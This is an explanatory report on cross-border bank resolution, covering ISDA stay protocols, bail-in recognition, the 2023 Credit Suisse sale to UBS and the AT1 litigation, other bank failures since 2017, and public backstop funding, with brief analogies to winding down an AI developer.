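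In November 2013, authorities from Germany, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and the United States asked ISDA to change its standard contract. Eighteen of the world's largest dealers agreed to the change in October 2014. According to ISDA (2014), their agreement extended stays to more than 90% of their outstanding derivatives, measured by the sums on which the payments are calculated.

ISDA used a protocol, a single document that amends many contracts at once. Each bank signs a letter, and the new terms apply to its existing contracts with every other signatory. Eighteen banks form 153 pairs, so one text replaced at least 153 separate negotiations. By signing, a firm accepts the resolution law that applies to each of its trading partners. In ISDA's example, the American firm would have agreed to the British stay, and the New York court would only have to enforce the firm's own contract.

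A second version followed in November 2015, and 21 banking groups signed it at launch. It added repurchase agreements, a form of short-term secured lending, and securities loans. It also filled a gap in American law. The US Bankruptcy Code does not stop trading partners from using cross-default clauses, yet the biggest American banks plan in their living wills to put the parent company into ordinary bankruptcy. Under the protocol, trading partners agree to a stay in that case too. A firm can still end its contract if the subsidiary it deals with fails to pay.

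### How signing became almost compulsory

A bank that signs gives up a right and gets the same concession from its rivals, but an investment fund that signs gets little in return, since the authorities are unlikely to put the fund into resolution. ISDA did not expect funds to join the 2015 protocol, although it was open to them.

Several countries therefore began to require banks to get their trading partners' consent to stays. In 2016 ISDA launched a version of its stay protocol for this purpose, which lets a firm choose the countries whose rules it accepts, according to Markets Media's *ISDA Launches Resolution Stay Jurisdictional Modular Protocol* (2016).

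The United States followed with a rule in September 2017. Shearman & Sterling's *Final Rule Issued on Qualified Financial Contracts* (2017) explains that American G-SIBs, and the American operations of foreign ones, had to amend many of their financial contracts to restrict immediate termination when the bank or an affiliate fails. The rule covers contracts that do not go through a clearing house, according to the Federal Reserve's *Restrictions on Qualified Financial Contracts of Systemically Important U.S. Banking Organizations* (2017). ISDA published another protocol in July 2018 to help firms comply, according to Mondaq's *ISDA Makes Changes With Latest US Resolution Stay Protocol*.

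A fund can still refuse a stay, but it then has to find trading partners other than the world's largest dealers. Regulators could impose this choice without direct power over the fund or foreign firms.

Banks signed the first protocol about a year after the authorities requested it. A treaty would have required governments to agree on terms, each country to then approve them, and states to give up some control over their courts. The protocol needed only the consent of private firms. Most of them already used the same standard contract, and a small number of banks held a large share of the business. A similar approach could work for the companies that supply an AI developer with computing power, but it would be slower if each used its own terms.

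ISDA presented its protocols as a temporary solution until countries passed comprehensive laws on recognition, but banks still depend on them more than a decade later. The protocols bind only firms that have signed them, cover only certain financial contracts and do not stop a host authority from ring-fencing.

### Getting foreign bondholders to accept a bail-in

Bonds raise the same problem as derivatives. If a Canadian bank sells bonds under New York law and a Canadian authority later turns them into shares, a bondholder might ask a New York court to order repayment. The remedy is again a contract clause, called contractual recognition, in which the investor agrees in advance to be bound by the foreign authority's decision.

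National rules differ in how far they rely on such clauses:

- The EU requires them in debt that a bank issues under the law of a non-EU country, unless that country's law or a binding agreement already makes the bail-in effective.
- Canada requires investors in all TLAC bonds to accept Canadian law on bail-in.
- Switzerland generally insists on Swiss law, and requires a consent clause as well.
- The United States requires American law for TLAC bonds, apart from some issued before the end of 2016.

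Several countries also ask for a legal opinion that a bail-in would hold up in the foreign court. The American approach is the safest because it needs no recognition from a foreign court, but it suits a country whose bond market is large enough to supply the money. Banks in smaller countries need foreign investors. In 2018, about 67% of all TLAC was in dollars.

Even if an investor has consented to a bail-in, American securities law counts turning a bond into a share as a sale, so the bank must either register the new shares or qualify for an exemption. According to the FSB, this applies to any TLAC bonds that American investors hold, whatever law governs them. The American securities regulator does not confirm exemptions in advance, so a bank has to rely on its lawyers' opinion. It may also have to give investors up-to-date accounts that show the effect of the bail-in, which would be hard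 to prepare over a weekend.

The FSB has set up a task force, led by an FDIC official, to look for common solutions to problems in carrying out bail-ins. In January 2026 the FSB still listed securities law and cross-border recognition among the problems it was working on.

### What a bail-in cannot do

A bail-in changes who has a claim on the bank, but it does not bring in any cash. The invented bank reopened with equity of 65 and still owed 1,385 to depositors and others. Suppose 700 of this is deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, and the bank has 150 in cash. If customers withdraw a quarter of those deposits in the first week, the bank needs 175. It would have to borrow or sell assets quickly, even though its capital ratio is higher than before the loss.

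Customers may well withdraw that much, because the bank has just publicly failed and they may not understand or believe the new figures. The FSB warns that even a recapitalised bank is likely to need more cash than usual when markets are volatile. If private lenders will not lend to it, the bank needs a public backstop.

Most buyers of TLAC bonds, who bear the losses when a bank fails, are asset managers, pension funds and insurers. They are safer owners than banks because their customers usually cannot all withdraw at once, although some investment funds do allow quick withdrawals. If other banks held the bonds, one bank's failure would use up the others' capital. The Basel Committee's rules therefore require banks to subtract most large holdings of these bonds from their own capital, but few countries had brought those rules into force by mid-2019.

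A government may hesitate to approve a bail-in that wipes out household savings held in loss-absorbing bonds. Japan requires these bonds to come in units of at least 10 million yen, and Hong Kong allows only professional investors to buy them. The FSB's standard has no such restriction, and some countries have not added one.

Losses can spread even if every bondholder can afford them. Investors who lose money on one bank's bonds may sell those of similar banks, which then have to pay more to replace their own debt as it falls due. G-SIBs issued $350 billion to $400 billion of TLAC a year in the three years before the 2019 review, so they depend on investors continuing to buy. The FSB found that banks could still sell the bonds when markets were under stress, though at a higher cost, but it had no evidence from the period just after a G-SIB bail-in. In March 2023, the Swiss authorities did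 not use the bail-in they had prepared for Credit Suisse, partly because they feared this kind of damage.

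## 2023: Credit Suisse had a resolution plan and was sold instead

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, had a crisis management group (CMG), a rehearsed plan for a single point of entry, and enough debt for a large bail-in. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor and resolution authority, gave the bank's resolution planning full marks months before it failed in March 2023, according to Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). But the Swiss authorities arranged a sale to its larger rival UBS instead of using the plan.

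### How the customers left

In *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the Swiss Parliament's Parliamentary Investigation Committee blamed the bank's failure on years of mismanagement. From 2012 to 2022 the bank lost a total of 32.3 billion Swiss francs (CHF), yet it paid CHF 31.7 billion in bonuses and other variable pay. (A franc was worth slightly more than a dollar in March 2023.) It also paid more than CHF 11 billion in fines, settlements and damages.

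In early October 2022, an Australian journalist's tweet about the collapse of a global bank set off speculation about Credit Suisse. Clients and trading partners withdrew up to CHF 12–15 billion a day, according to the FSB. The bank could pay them because it held CHF 230 billion in liquid assets, or 180% of the roughly CHF 128 billion outflow that international rules assume for a month of stress. By 22 December, customers had withdrawn around CHF 130 billion, about as much as the rules assume for a month, but over almost three months.

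Credit Suisse decided three times that autumn not to take an emergency loan from the Swiss National Bank (SNB), partly because it would have had to report the loan, which might have frightened more customers.

The finance ministry later appointed outside experts to review the crisis. *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (Expert Group on Banking Stability, 2023) concluded that the bank had remained well capitalised until the end, and that customers left because they no longer trusted its management and conduct. The parliamentary inquiry's findings cast some doubt on the conclusion about capital. In 2017 FINMA had let the group's parent bank offset the effect of a stricter accounting rule on the value of its subsidiaries. Without this concession, the parent bank's capital ratio would have fallen to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum.

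### The resolution that FINMA prepared

FINMA began intensive meetings with Credit Suisse's crisis management group in the summer of 2022 and started drafting a resolution order in mid-October. In early November it held a planned valuation exercise with American and British authorities and decided to use the bank's live figures. It did a second valuation in March 2023. Credit Suisse had learned to produce mid-month accounts within five days, which helped FINMA shorten the notice it needed for a resolution from 7–10 days to 5.

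The plan was an open-bank bail-in. Over one weekend, FINMA would have taken these steps:

- cancel all the existing shares
- cancel about CHF 16 billion of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, a form of debt that counts as capital because its holders can lose everything if the bank gets into serious trouble
- turn about CHF 57 billion of other bonds into new shares
- replace the bank's managers

The bank could also have borrowed up to CHF 100 billion from the SNB under a government guarantee. It would have reopened on Monday 20 March with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, compared with 13% for the hypothetical bank in the earlier bail-in example.

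FINMA could probably have reopened the bank after converting only some of the bonds. It planned to convert them all because restructuring would have been expensive and bankruptcy would have been the only fallback if the capital ran out. No private savers were known to hold the bonds, so FINMA did not face the political problem of wiping out household savings.

The public money was the weakest part of the package because Switzerland had no law that allowed it. The FSB had recommended public backstops in 2016, and by 2018 both FINMA and the SNB wanted one, but the government did not settle the main terms until spring 2022. In November 2022 it considered creating the backstop by emergency decree, but held back because the authorities saw no immediate need and Credit Suisse feared a bad reaction in the markets. FINMA could therefore tell the host authorities only that the money was highly likely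 to be available.

The authorities also worked on a sale during these months. In October 2022, the SNB's chairman sounded out the chairman of UBS on the sidelines of a conference in Washington. Other informal talks followed, mostly with the chairman of Credit Suisse, and FINMA did not hear about all of them. At the end of December, FINMA told Credit Suisse to prepare for an emergency sale. By mid-January, the bank had named four potential buyers and set up a data room for them.

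### Five days in March

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, and investors became nervous about weak banks everywhere. The parliamentary committee reconstructed what happened in Switzerland over the following week:

- **Wednesday 15 March.** The chairman of the Saudi National Bank, a large shareholder, said that it would invest no more in Credit Suisse, and withdrawals accelerated. At noon the Swiss authorities agreed that they needed a solution by Sunday evening. UBS gave them a page of conditions for a takeover that afternoon. The SNB and FINMA announced in the evening that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. At about 9 pm the bank applied for emergency loans.
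- **Thursday 16 March.** The SNB approved the loans. The government issued an emergency ordinance that created the missing backstop, but did not publish it until Sunday.
- **Friday 17 March.** Credit Suisse needed a further emergency loan. The competition commission learned of the possible merger, had no time to examine it and left the decision to FINMA.
- **Saturday 18 March.** FINMA sent near-final drafts of its resolution documents to the CMG in the morning. Its chair asked Sergio Ermotti, a former head of UBS, whether he would run a restructured Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse suggested the asset manager BlackRock as a buyer, but BlackRock declined. By evening the resolution order was ready to sign and UBS had agreed terms with the authorities. Credit Suisse's chairman then learned that UBS was offering CHF 1 billion.
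- **Sunday 19 March.** Credit Suisse called the terms unacceptable. Officials told its chairman that without a deal the bank would no longer be viable and they would have to wind it up. They increased the state guarantees, UBS raised its price to CHF 3 billion, and the two banks agreed that afternoon.

UBS negotiated mainly with the government, which settled the terms on Saturday without involving Credit Suisse directly. The committee considered the government's active role appropriate because it produced a deal in time, but found that it could leave unclear who was ultimately responsible.

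### Who paid under the sale

Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion. An emergency decree removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the merger. Even in a resolution, FINMA's ordinary powers would not have let it override UBS's shareholders, because the Key Attributes let an authority override the shareholders of a failing bank but not those of its buyer.

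The government also agreed to share losses on a set of Credit Suisse's assets. UBS would bear the first CHF 5 billion and the state the next CHF 9 billion. UBS would bear any losses beyond that.

The sale and the prepared resolution would have treated investors quite differently:

| | Sale to UBS | Prepared resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | CHF 3 billion in UBS shares | Nothing |
| AT1 bondholders, owed about CHF 16 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
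| Other bail-in bondholders, owed about CHF 57 billion | Kept their bonds | New shares in Credit Suisse |
| Swiss state | Guaranteed CHF 100 billion in loans and up to CHF 9 billion in losses | Guaranteed CHF 100 billion in loans |

Shareholders kept some value in the sale while AT1 bondholders lost everything, which the FSB noted was a departure from the usual order of claims. The bonds had already lost much of their market value, falling to about CHF 5 billion by the Friday before the sale.

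The parliamentary committee added up the public support, in billions of francs:

| Support | Made available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| SNB emergency loans under existing rules | 48 | 48 |
| SNB loans without collateral but with priority in a bankruptcy | 100 | 50 |
| SNB loans with a government guarantee | 100 | 70 |
| Loss guarantee for UBS | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 257 | 168 |

Credit Suisse had repaid the government-backed loans by the end of May. UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August, and the state earned about CHF 200 million in fees. Taxpayers lost nothing, but the expert group judged that the guarantee had exposed them to a real risk.

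### Was a sale the safer choice?

The Swiss authorities feared that a resolution would not win customers back. Urban Angehrn, then FINMA's chief executive, said that the surviving bank "would still have been Credit Suisse", with its reputation damaged further. This is their most persuasive reason, because a bail-in provides capital and customers had not left for lack of it. The SNB had argued in December that emergency lending could stop a sudden panic but could not reverse a long decline in trust.

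Credit Suisse's use of the government-backed loans supports this concern. It drew CHF 70 billion on the Monday after the sale, even though the deal had calmed the markets. If it had reopened alone and needed the same amount, CHF 30 billion of the facility would have remained. That would have covered two to three days of withdrawals at the fastest pace of the previous October, though the SNB might have lent more by other means.

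On the other hand, customers of the resolved bank would have seen new managers and an unusually large amount of capital. The expert group calculated that the bail-in would have added about CHF 73 billion, enough to absorb large losses during a restructuring. The FSB left open whether a bank can regain trust this way, and no G-SIB has tried. With the takeover, customers knew by Monday morning that a stronger bank was buying Credit Suisse.

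The authorities also feared contagion, because several American banks had just failed. Thomas Jordan, then the SNB's chairman, said a resolution at that moment "could have become the trigger for a global financial crisis".

Most of the people the expert group interviewed, including foreign officials, thought this danger was considerably smaller. Thirteen large investors told the FSB's reviewers that the market had expected a resolution with losses for bondholders, and that they saw Credit Suisse's troubles as particular to that bank. However, the investors gave these views in July, when they already knew the crisis had passed.

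The parliamentary committee heard a different account. Swiss officials believed their counterparts abroad wanted a quick merger and expected a financial meltdown if Credit Suisse went into "liquidation". But the committee's English summary also uses "liquidation" for resolution planning, so it is unclear whether the foreign officials feared a bail-in or a bankruptcy. Host authorities told the FSB they had been ready to support the resolution and confident that it could go ahead. They may well have preferred a merger and still thought the plan would work.

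The expert group accepted that a pessimistic view of contagion was justifiable, but the evidence for it was thin. Officials started estimating the economic cost of each option in January but had not finished when the run began. The full cabinet did not hear the results until 18 March, and received them only orally.

Legal risk was the authorities' third concern, and it does not clearly favour the sale. In line with the Key Attributes, a Swiss court could have awarded creditors compensation for a resolution but could not have reversed it. The AT1 bonds were written off outside resolution, without that protection from reversal, and a Swiss court has since revoked the write-off.

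### Obstacles across borders

American investors held a significant part of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds, so American securities law applied to the planned conversion. Registering the new shares would have taken far longer than a weekend, so the bank needed an exemption. The most likely one has three conditions:

- The company that owed the debt must also issue the new shares.
- Only the existing bondholders may receive them.
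- Nobody may earn a fee for persuading bondholders to take part.

FINMA worked through the problem with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the bank's American lawyers. According to the expert group, FINMA became reasonably confident that the bail-in would qualify. SEC staff still saw legal challenges, including the need for up-to-date accounts. Nobody could be sure how an American court would rule, because no G-SIB had converted such bonds before. The expert group saw similar risks in Japan and possibly elsewhere.

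The sale had to comply with American securities law too, because some of the Credit Suisse shareholders receiving UBS shares were American. UBS registered the new shares with the SEC and completed the merger on 12 June, almost three months after announcing it. The merger could wait for registration because customers already knew who would own the bank, but an open-bank bail-in has to provide new capital at once.

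The SEC was not a member of the CMG when the crisis began. FINMA invited it to join in November 2022, along with the New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervised the bank's New York branch. The SEC took some time to join because its commissioners had to approve the terms of the group's cooperation agreements. The FSB has since recommended that both agencies join the CMGs of banks with similar American business. The planners of an AI developer's wind-down could make the same mistake by leaving out authorities that don't supervise the company but whose law the plan would have to satisfy.

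Translation also took time. FINMA wrote its legal documents in German, and the host authorities needed English translations of drafts that were still changing. They had to study these before they could prepare to recognise the Swiss order in their own countries. Recognition in Britain was especially important because English law governed some of the bonds.

Finally, the authorities had less than a full weekend. In winter, Tokyo's stock exchange opens at 1 am on Monday, Swiss time, so they needed to announce a solution on Sunday evening. FINMA had contacted Asian supervisors before 19 March through a separate regional group, which helped them give the markets a consistent message. The FSB advised home authorities to speak early to countries where markets open first and to some outside the CMG. The AT1 write-off alarmed investors in other banks' AT1 bonds, and authorities in Britain, Hong Kong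 and the EU issued statements to reassure them.

### The option nobody prepared

The authorities could in principle have sold Credit Suisse to UBS through a resolution. According to the FSB, FINMA would have cancelled the shares, the AT1 bonds and another class of capital bonds, imposed some losses on the bail-in bonds, and transferred the bank to UBS. Customers would have gained the security of a stronger owner, and investors would have lost money in the normal order.

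FINMA had not planned for a sale of Credit Suisse through resolution because it considered the bank too large and complex to transfer whole. That reason looks weak in hindsight, since UBS agreed within five days to buy the whole bank. Such a sale would still have required emergency law to override UBS's shareholders, and probably public loans.

The expert group thought the resolution plan may have gone unused partly because it was inflexible. FINMA had prepared only an open-bank bail-in. If it had moved the business to a bridge bank, as American plans do, it might have had more time to reduce the legal risks and look for buyers. But a bridge bank is a different company from the one that owed the debt, so its shares would probably not have met the first condition of the American exemption, and the authorities would have needed another exemption or a registration.

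If an AI developer ran out of money, authorities would probably also look for a buyer first. Few companies could take over a very large model and keep it running, and most of them would be competitors. If the developer's resolution plan covered a sale, the competition authority could study likely buyers before the crisis, instead of having only two days as the Swiss commission did.

### Did the plan fail its first test?

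The FSB concluded that the crisis had shown that the international framework was sound, because the framework gave the Swiss authorities "an executable alternative" to the merger. Its reviewers found no material obstacle to a resolution. FINMA told them it would have carried out the bail-in if the merger talks had failed.

Critics replied that a plan is not credible if the authorities decline to use it in its first large test. The Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, strengthened their case by saying that a global bank "cannot simply be wound up". She said the law allowed it but the economic damage would be considerable, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

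The expert group found that the decision had surprised and even disappointed foreign supervisors, who had rehearsed the plan with FINMA. Several interviewees said some foreign authorities were now less confident that Switzerland would carry out a resolution of UBS. The group considered it an open question whether the plan could have worked.

The parliamentary inquiry also concluded that the authorities had apparently not agreed on resolution, or any other plan, as their fallback. By Sunday they had developed three options: a takeover by UBS (forced if necessary), a restructuring by FINMA, and temporary public ownership. The inquiry could not establish which they would have chosen if the talks had failed.

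FINMA had the legal power to start a resolution alone, but it could not lend the bank money. The expert group pointed out that this gave the SNB an effective veto, although it found no sign that the SNB had threatened to withhold loans. A resolution authority that depends on another institution for cash needs that institution's commitment before a crisis.

The FSB was assessing its own standard, and it consulted the authorities involved when preparing its review. Its evidence that the documents, valuations and host authorities were ready is still strong, and the parliamentary committee independently confirmed that the order was ready to sign. Whether the bank would have survived after reopening is much less certain. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of preparation than for bail-in as a way to save a bank that customers no longer trust.

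FINMA's defence was more modest than the FSB's. Angehrn said the plans gave the authorities options that "simply did not exist ten years ago", Swissinfo reported. The prepared resolution may also have helped the merger talks, because officials could tell Credit Suisse's chairman on Sunday that they had an alternative.

Switzerland could not arrange a similar sale if UBS failed, because no other Swiss bank is large enough to buy it. UBS had about CHF 100 billion of debt available for a bail-in when the expert group reported, so the conversion of debt into equity would also be much larger than the one the authorities avoided in 2023.

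### The AT1 bonds in court

FINMA gave two legal grounds for writing off the AT1 bonds: the bonds' terms, under which extraordinary public support could trigger a write-off, and Article 5a of the emergency ordinance, which allowed FINMA to order one. The law firm Borel & Barbey (2025) notes that the government added that article on the day of the write-off.

About 3,000 investors challenged the order. On 1 October 2025, in a partial decision on a test case, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked it for lack of a legal basis, according to the court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025). According to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025), the court found that the event described in the bonds' terms had not occurred, and that Credit Suisse had enough capital and met its regulatory requirements. It also held that Article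 5a was unconstitutional.

FINMA considered Credit Suisse no longer viable because it was running out of cash, but in its ruling the court gave weight to the bank's sound capital position. Investors and authorities would have less to argue about if the contracts for such bonds stated clearly whether a shortage of cash, or a public loan to relieve it, is enough to trigger a write-off.

The bondholders have not yet recovered their money through this ruling. The court left open whether the write-off must be reversed, according to Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025). It is also unclear who would pay, and Clancy and Wilkes (2025) report in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt* that UBS might owe billions or nothing.

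FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, Switzerland's highest court. The Federal Administrative Court then suspended all the other AT1 cases until the Supreme Court decides (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025).

Several rulings in 2026 favored the authorities. In July, a New York appeals court rejected a suit that AT1 bondholders had brought against Switzerland (*US-Berufungsgericht lehnt Klage gegen Schweiz um AT1-Anleihen ab*, 2026). In *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, from September, Feller and Frey (2026) described a Federal Supreme Court decision that upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue.

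In October the Federal Supreme Court ruled that the finance ministry had lawfully cut or cancelled the bonuses of Credit Suisse's top three levels of management (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026). The Federal Administrative Court had held that the government could only suspend the bonuses during the rescue. The Supreme Court said this reading of the law was too narrow and ignored the legislature's intent (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026).

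The bonus ruling may encourage FINMA, since it overturned a decision by the same lower court. But the AT1 case also depends on the wording of the bonds and on whether Article 5a was constitutional, so the outcome could differ. The appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026. If FINMA loses, the lower court will still have to decide whether to reverse the write-off.

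## Other bank failures since 2017, and the repairs after Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse is the only G-SIB that has come close to resolution, so most evidence of how resolution powers work comes from smaller banks. In each of these four cases, customers were withdrawing money faster than the bank could raise it.

| Bank | Trigger | What the authorities did | Time available | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
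| Banco Popular, 2017 | Run after years of losses on property loans | Wrote off the owners' and junior investors' claims and sold the bank for €1 | One night, after a few days' search for buyers | Shareholders and holders of capital bonds |
| Sberbank Europe, 2022 | Run after Russia invaded Ukraine | Froze payments, sold two subsidiaries and closed the parent | About two days | Mainly the Russian owner |
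| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Run after a loss on securities | Guaranteed all deposits and set up a bridge bank | One weekend | Investors, and other banks through a levy |
| Silicon Valley Bank UK, 2023 | Run caused by the parent's troubles | Sold the company for £1 | One weekend | The American parent |

### Banco Popular: sold before the branches opened

Popular was Spain's sixth-largest bank, with about €147 billion in assets. It had never recovered from its lending to property developers before 2008. On 31 May 2017, Reuters reported that an EU official had warned of a possible wind-down, and withdrawals grew. Emergency loans from the Bank of Spain ran out in about two days.

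On the evening of 6 June, the European Central Bank (ECB) declared Popular failing or likely to fail because it would soon be unable to pay its debts. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) had already begun looking for a buyer, and only Santander, a larger Spanish bank, made an offer. Overnight the SRB cancelled Popular's shares and AT1 bonds, turned another class of capital bonds into new shares, and sold those shares to Santander for €1. Popular's branches opened as usual on 7 June.

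The accounting firm Deloitte had less than two weeks to value the bank, and its estimates ranged from a surplus of €1.3 billion to a deficit of €8.2 billion. Santander raised about €7 billion from its own shareholders to support the purchase.

The SRB's resolution plan for Popular had called for a bail-in. That would have provided capital, but the bank needed cash and an owner that depositors trusted, so the SRB was probably right to depart from the plan. The case is good evidence for a quick sale and for writing off capital bonds, but it did not test converting a bank's ordinary debt, because Popular's ordinary bondholders lost nothing.

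About 300,000 shareholders lost their whole investment, including many households that had bought new shares a year earlier. Santander later offered some of these customers bonds worth up to €980 million in total, partly to keep their business. Investors also sued. The EU's General Court rejected the first challenges to the resolution in June 2022, five years after the sale.

### Sberbank Europe: a failure that began with a war

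Sberbank Europe was a Vienna-based group with about €13.6 billion in assets and subsidiaries across central and south-eastern Europe. It belonged to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which the Russian state controls. Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February 2022, and the United States announced sanctions on Sberbank the same day. Customers withdrew deposits from Sberbank Europe, which the ECB attributed to the effect of geopolitical tensions on the group's reputation. By Sunday the ECB had judged the Austrian parent and its Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries failing or likely to fail.

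The SRB froze most payments until the end of Tuesday, though depositors could still take out a small amount each day. It used the two days to find local buyers. Hrvatska poštanska banka bought the Croatian subsidiary, and NLB, Slovenia's largest bank, bought the Slovenian one. Both subsidiaries reopened on Wednesday under their new owners.

The SRB decided that the public interest did not require it to resolve the Austrian parent, which closed under national law. Austria's deposit insurer paid the insured depositors and later recovered its money from the bank's assets. The Czech Republic and Hungary, which are outside the banking union, closed the subsidiaries in their own countries.

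Under the Key Attributes, host authorities can usually look to the whole group's home authority for leadership and support. In this case the ultimate parent was in Moscow, and European authorities could hardly rely on it for money, so they had to deal with the group country by country. They could do this because each subsidiary had its own capital, customers and licence, which meant a local bank could buy and run it.

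A conflict between governments could also cut an AI developer's foreign subsidiary off from its parent. If the subsidiary only sold access to a model running in the parent's country, a local buyer would get its office and customer list but not the model. A subsidiary with its own copy of the weights would be easier to sell, but it would also give the host country control of the model.

### Silicon Valley Bank: one run and two solutions

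When California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on Friday 10 March 2023, the FDIC first followed its normal practice. Insured customers would have their money by Monday. Those with more than the $250,000 insurance limit would receive an advance within a week and a claim on whatever the FDIC recovered. More than 90% of SVB's deposits were above the limit, and many belonged to young companies that had wages to pay.

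The FDIC normally has to resolve a failed bank by the method that costs its insurance fund least. The law allows a systemic risk exception if that method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. On Sunday evening, American officials used the exception to guarantee every deposit at SVB and at Signature Bank, a New York bank that had also just failed.

The Federal Reserve also offered loans to all other banks. It accepted government bonds as security at their face value, although rising interest rates had reduced their market price. A bank that held a bond with a face value of 100 and a market price of 85 could borrow 100 against it instead of selling it and taking the kind of loss that had started the run on SVB.

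On Monday the FDIC moved SVB's deposits and nearly all its assets into a bridge bank. Two weeks later First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, bought the bridge bank's deposits and loans. The FDIC estimated its loss at about $20 billion. It recovered the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature through a special levy on other banks, mostly large ones. SVB's shareholders and the parent company's bondholders had no protection.

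The Bank of England found a buyer for the British subsidiary in time. HSBC took it over on Monday morning, so depositors above the insurance limit kept their money without a state guarantee. HSBC paid £1 for the company and later recorded a provisional gain of $1.5 billion on it. The subsidiary was evidently worth far more once its customers felt safe, but that value went to HSBC rather than to the American parent's creditors.

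The difference in outcome seems to be due more to the availability of a buyer than to the law. The FDIC also sought bids that weekend, for a bank many times larger, but received none it could accept.

When SVB failed, the authorities of friendly countries secured local assets within days, much as they had in 2008. Canada's regulator took control of the Canadian branch over the weekend, and Germany's froze payments at the German branch on Monday. The American guarantee did not cover deposits at SVB's branch in the Cayman Islands, so depositors there became ordinary creditors. SVB did too little business abroad for any of this to cause wider trouble.

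### Were the American powers too frightening to use?

American regulators and banks had spent more than a decade preparing living wills and planning for a receivership under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act. Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, asks why nobody seemed to use the living wills or Title II in March 2023. SVB had submitted a living will to the FDIC only the year before.

One of his two explanations is that both tools deal with a single firm, whereas a panic affects many. If ten banks hold similar bonds and one suffers a run, the authorities could resolve that bank perfectly and customers of the other nine still wouldn't know whether theirs was next. A promise that covers all ten banks can calm them, and the Federal Reserve's lending offer in 2023 was such a promise.

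His other explanation is that officials will rarely try an untested tool during a panic. They don't know how markets will react, bankers and investors are lobbying for a bailout, and a mistake could put millions of people out of work. A bailout has worked before. Each bailout makes the untested tool less credible, so officials have even less reason to rely on it next time. Zhang sees the same hesitation in Switzerland's treatment of Credit Suisse.

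The legal threshold for Title II is also high, because the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Treasury Secretary must all agree to use it. But the systemic risk exception requires the same approvals, and officials obtained them over a weekend. Fear of using Title II is therefore a better explanation for why officials have not used it than the approvals it requires.

SVB is an imperfect test of either tool, however. The FDIC did not need Title II for SVB itself, because it could use its existing full powers over insured banks. The parent company filed for ordinary bankruptcy a week later without causing further panic. The parent was also too small to need a living will under Title I, and the document SVB filed in 2022 came under the FDIC's separate rule for insured banks. Credit Suisse is much stronger evidence of reluctance, because the authorities had prepared a complete resolution and did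 not use it.

Zhang proposes extending the regime to firms that are "almost too big to fail", meaning large, complex firms whose failure could cause real disruption but which regulators could plausibly put into resolution without threatening the whole system. Using the regime on them would give officials experience and show investors that the authorities were willing to act. The FDIC's record with ordinary banks supports the idea. The agency has handled more than 3,500 failures since 1933 and can usually close a bank on Friday and reopen it on Monday.

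Practice of this kind would address the hesitation, but the FDIC would still be using Title II to resolve one firm at a time, and in a general panic the government would probably still have to support the other firms. Experience with medium-sized firms would also teach officials little about cooperation between countries, because such firms do less business abroad.

Europe has moved in a similar direction. A 2025 British law lets the Bank of England recapitalise a failing small bank with money from the deposit insurance scheme, which other banks then repay. The Bank would no longer need to find a buyer over a weekend, as it did with HSBC. In June 2025, EU negotiators agreed on changes meant to make resolution practical for more small and medium-sized banks, also with help from deposit insurers.

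Regulators say they are ready. In 2024 the FDIC published an account of how it would carry out a Title II receivership of a very large bank. The head of the SRB said that authorities were better prepared for another Credit Suisse (Bautzer, 2026, *Regulators better prepared for next Credit Suisse, says SRB head*). The article also cites stronger FSB guidance on international cooperation, but notes a need for more mutual support within the EU.

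This answer is convincing about documents and procedures, but less convincing about willingness to act, which regulators cannot demonstrate until a very large bank fails. But they can remove some of the practical reasons for hesitating, and most of the repairs since 2023 are meant to do this.

### Public backstops: where the cash would come from

The resolution prepared for Credit Suisse depended on a public backstop that Swiss law did not yet provide. An authority may be unwilling to start a resolution if it cannot promise the bank cash.

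In 2026, the FSB examined this weakness across its membership. The reviewers applied the sixth Key Attribute, which covers funding, and the FSB's more detailed funding principles, under the terms of reference in *Thematic Peer Review on Public Sector Backstop Funding Mechanisms* (2026).

The FSB published the results for 19 jurisdictions on 9 October 2026. Only the United States, Britain, Japan and Hong Kong complied fully, according to *EU:s krisfond får underbetyg* (Colliander, 2026). The EU's banking union, China, Switzerland, Turkey, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade.

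ПРАЙМ's *Большинство стран G20 потенциально не готовы к банковскому кризису* (2026) reports that about half of the jurisdictions had material gaps. Fewer than half had a clearly defined mechanism that could provide enough cash in time.

The overall grades hide large differences. The banking union received top marks for protecting taxpayers from losses and discouraging moral hazard (here, the risk that banks take less care because they expect public money). It could also pay out quickly, but the amount it could pay is a problem.

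The Single Resolution Fund, which banks pay for, held a little over €81 billion at the start of 2026. If that ran out, the fund could try to borrow from investors. But it has no credit rating and would be selling bonds for the first time in the middle of a crisis, so the FSB did not assume that it could raise enough money in time.

Euro countries had planned to add up to €68 billion from the European Stability Mechanism, their joint rescue fund. All of them must ratify the change, and Italy has not. In May 2026 the others stopped pressing Italy before its election, according to Colliander. The FSB counts only mechanisms already in law, so the planned money did not improve the grade.

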